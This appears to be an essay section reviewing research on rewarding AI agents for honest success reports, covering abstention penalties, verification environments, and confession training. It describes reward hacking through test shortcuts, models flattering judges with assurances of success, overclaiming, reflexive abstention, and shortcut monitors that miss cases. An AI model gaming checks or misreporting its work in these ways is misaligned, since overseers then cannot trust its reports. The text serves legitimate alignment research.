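Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained agents to recover when a tool fails. They injected tool errors into more than 50,000 runs and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps. When the agent runs, its software also matches each error to the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and applies its recorded recovery action. Before training, four models recovered from 22–50% of failures on the main benchmark. With both training and the stored failures, they recovered from 80–96%. Without the stored failures, the trained models recovered from 49–81%, so the lookup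 accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the figures may not match performance with real tools. The larger limitation for gray failures is that the lookup starts only when the software detects an error, so it would miss a fault that raises none. The stored failures include timeouts and invalid API passwords, which both raise explicit errors.

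### What makes a reward usable

Reinforcement learning can only be as good as its scores. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, judges a source of scores by three properties. It should be scalable (cheap enough for training), faithful (close to what the user wants) and robust (accurate even on unusual work and when a model is learning to exploit it). The team finds that the common sources each lack one:

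| Source of the score | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row seems generous, since the reviewing agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were right only 53% of the time.

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays useful as a model improves. When it trained a model with automated tests as the only reward, the model increasingly passed them by using shortcuts, such as finding the published fix. The team then added a monitor that penalized such runs, and kept updating its list of shortcuts. The share of benchmark issues that the model solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40% to 61%. Since a similar monitor also graded the results, any shortcut it did not detect would have counted as a solution without a shortcut.

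The team's work on web pages supports checking software by using it as a user would. When judges had only the code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that had recordings of a script clicking through the running page avoided this problem, and the resulting model did better on the test tasks.

Evaluating whole programs proved harder. The evaluating agent often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions and missed that the program as a whole was broken. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it. With successive instructions against these faults, the agent picked the best of up to four programs in 67% of tasks, up from 58%. An even longer list of rules lowered the share to 60%.

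### A reward for reporting success

Suppose that an agent must end each task by reporting either "works" or "not established", and that an outside check then determines whether the system works. The agent receives +1 for a correct "works", 0 for "not established" and −*c* for a false "works". If the system works with probability *q*, reporting "works" earns on average

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*).

This is more than 0 when

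*q* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4, the agent should claim success only if it is more than 80% sure. The threshold is 50% for *c* = 1, 90% for *c* = 9 and 99% for *c* = 99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such thresholds in the instructions for ordinary language model tests.

For the 20-copy service, suppose again that there is a 30% chance that one copy missed the new configuration:

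| Independent requests, all successful | Probability that the service works | Average reward for "works" when *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | −0.45 |
| 20 | 87% | +0.33 |
| 59 | 98% | +0.90 |

After one request, the agent should report "not established" or keep checking. The reward therefore encourages the agent to gather evidence but doesn't increase with the number of checks, because the agent could inflate that number with useless checks.

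Rewards of this form have worked for answering questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles and let it answer "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell from 15% to below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. Stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on eleven leading models of the time, which typically declined less than 1% of questions even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

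The reward gives the agent a reason to report its uncertainty accurately. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the reward does not ensure that the agent knows its chance of being right. An agent that is 95% sure after one request will still report "works".

Ordinary training software can also stop the size of the penalty from mattering. In a common method called GRPO, a model attempts each task several times. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts end in a false "works", which scores −*c*, and half in "not established", which scores 0. The adjusted scores are −1 and +1 for any positive *c*, so a penalty of 4 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1.

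He, He and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and removed the division. They also adjusted the rewards so that large penalties would not dominate training. When they raised the target accuracy in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy was still below 90%.

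### How an agent could game the reward

An agent that always reports "not established" never loses a point. If an agent's claims of success are right half the time and *c* = 4, it loses an average of 1.5 points per claim, so it may learn to stop claiming success before it learns to check its work. Mohamadi and colleagues' model declined every puzzle when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training but later recovered.

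To discourage constant abstention, developers can include many tasks that the agent can complete and verify, and reward completed work separately. They could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent's checks improve, although this last suggestion is an inference.

An agent can also learn to please a judge. Yang and colleagues describe a model that learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making its work more accurate. An outside check of the system itself removes this incentive, because the wording of the report can't change the result. The report's other claims still need to be compared with the agent's records. Yang and colleagues suggest testing the scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is faithful and one with too many caveats. Without the third, an agent might learn that claiming almost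 nothing is safest.

The outside check has to cover both verdicts. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether short Python functions were correct. The models were always rewarded for answering "correct", but were rewarded for answering "buggy" only if they also gave an input that made the function fail. If the average reward for attempting to prove a bug was too far below the reward for "correct", the models generally learned to call buggy functions correct. When it was three times the reward for "correct", two models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Developers who plant the faults themselves know the right verdict in every case, so they don't have to reward an unchecked one.

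### Training models to confess

Models can also be trained to give an honest account after the work is done. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models in 2025 to add a separate confession after their main answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model did the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. The paper also describes a related method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes then admitted hidden goals more often. The paper's own method trains additional weights to produce the honest report and switches them off during the main task, so this training cannot make the model worse at that task.

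Later work shows that such honesty can easily change during other training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same reinforcement learning 20 times on a small model that already tended to admit failure. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value, and the reward depended only on the answer. The trained models solved 34% to 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, ten runs that continued from the same halfway point with different random choices ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

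Feng and colleagues made the models more consistent by penalizing changes from the starting model's behavior on failed attempts. This roughly halved the variation, though the models also solved somewhat fewer problems. In a larger model, it also reduced the share of failures falsely reported as successes from 27% to 14%. Rewarding admissions of failure directly worked only while the model still made some, since training cannot reinforce behavior that no longer occurs. These were small models on artificial tasks, and a few other model families varied less.

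A model's confession also needs checking. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that how often models confessed to planted traits varied greatly with the question asked. One model with no planted trait falsely confessed to a specific hidden goal.

### Environments with hidden partial faults

The method below for teaching an agent to find gray failures is an inference from these results, and none of the studies above tested it. Developers would create many small services, plant a partial fault in some of them and leave the others healthy. Suppose the fault is a single copy with the old configuration, and *c* = 4. An agent that sees an error and does not repair it reports "not established". The total reward over 100 services would be:

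| What the agent does | All 100 faulty | None faulty | 40 faulty, 60 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one request; reports "works" if it succeeds | −380 | +100 | −92 |
| Always reports "not established" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends 59 independent requests; reports "works" if all succeed | −19 | +100 | +52 |
| Reads all 20 configurations, repairs any old one, reports "works" | +100 | +100 | +100 |

Agents are rewarded for finding out whether a service is faulty only when their tasks include both faulty and working services. If every service is faulty, an agent that always abstains scores higher than one that tests carefully but repairs nothing. A single request scores as well as the most thorough check when all the services work.

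The healthy services should look the same as the faulty ones at first. Bottman and Oblomkov did this by making a single change to a correct function to create each buggy one. The faults should also vary, because an agent that has seen only old configurations may learn only to compare configurations. Some kinds of fault should appear only in the final test, to show whether the habit transfers.

Some training tasks should be impossible to complete fully. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that if tasks are so easy that models always do the work they report, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) describes a task that avoids this problem. The agent is given 17 tests for a small program it must write. One test contradicts the instructions, so every correct program fails that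 test. To earn the reward, the agent must write a correct program and report the failed test.

Ghosh's grader compares the agent's report with a log of its commands that the agent cannot alter. Before using a task, Ghosh confirms that the grader accepts honest solutions and rejects a set of deliberate cheats. This applies the idea of sabotage validation to the reward.

### Which habits to train and which to enforce

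For each habit, developers can choose between training the agent and building a fixed rule into the software around it:

| Habit | Possible training signal | What a fixed rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking from the user's position | A hidden test of what the user was trying to do | Repeat common user actions after every change |
| Spreading samples | A fault on one copy or in one group of customers | Query every copy; open a new connection for each request |
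| Proving that a check can fail | The check must fail on a faulty version and pass on a healthy one | Ignore any check that has never failed |
| Rechecking later | A fault that returns after the report | Keep monitoring after the agent's session ends |
| Admitting ignorance | The reward for reports | Label missing results; require a list of what the agent did not test |

The studies above did not compare the two approaches, so the following judgments are inferences.

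Checking from the user's position is a good candidate for training. A rule can have the agent repeat last month's common actions, but the agent still has to work out what this user was trying to do. Luo and colleagues instructed their teacher to check this way, and part of the students' improvement carried over to a different kind of task. The researchers did not measure whether the students tested through the public interface more often.

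Spreading samples across groups is mostly a job for a short script, which can read all 20 configurations every time, while a trained agent might sometimes forget to. Training could still help agents check groups that no script lists, such as customers with accented letters in their names, but none of these studies tested whether agents can learn to do so.

Software can require an agent to show that its checks can fail, but choosing a realistic fault to test them on takes judgment. The Qwen team already applies such a rule to its training tasks, accepting a test script only if it fails on the original code and passes on the repaired code. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov's training raised the share of a model's proofs that were valid from 66% to 77%. This suggests that models can learn to produce better evidence when a program checks it, though the result comes from one narrow task.

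Monitoring software should handle rechecks after the agent's session ends, but training can still teach the agent to restart a service and test it again before reporting. Training on faults that take days to return would be far too slow unless the environment could simulate the passage of time.

The best evidence that training works is for admitting ignorance. Mohamadi and colleagues' method also worked on a set of medical questions that the model had not trained on. But this evidence comes from answers to questions, while an agent's work report contains many claims of different kinds. Software can label a timeout, but it cannot determine whether 59 successful requests justify the claim that a service works for everyone.

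A fixed report format might also make the trained habit more reliable. Feng and colleagues trained a model to use a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When a marker in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly after further training. Without such a cue, the phrase's frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. A required line in the report for what the agent did not test could act as a similar cue.
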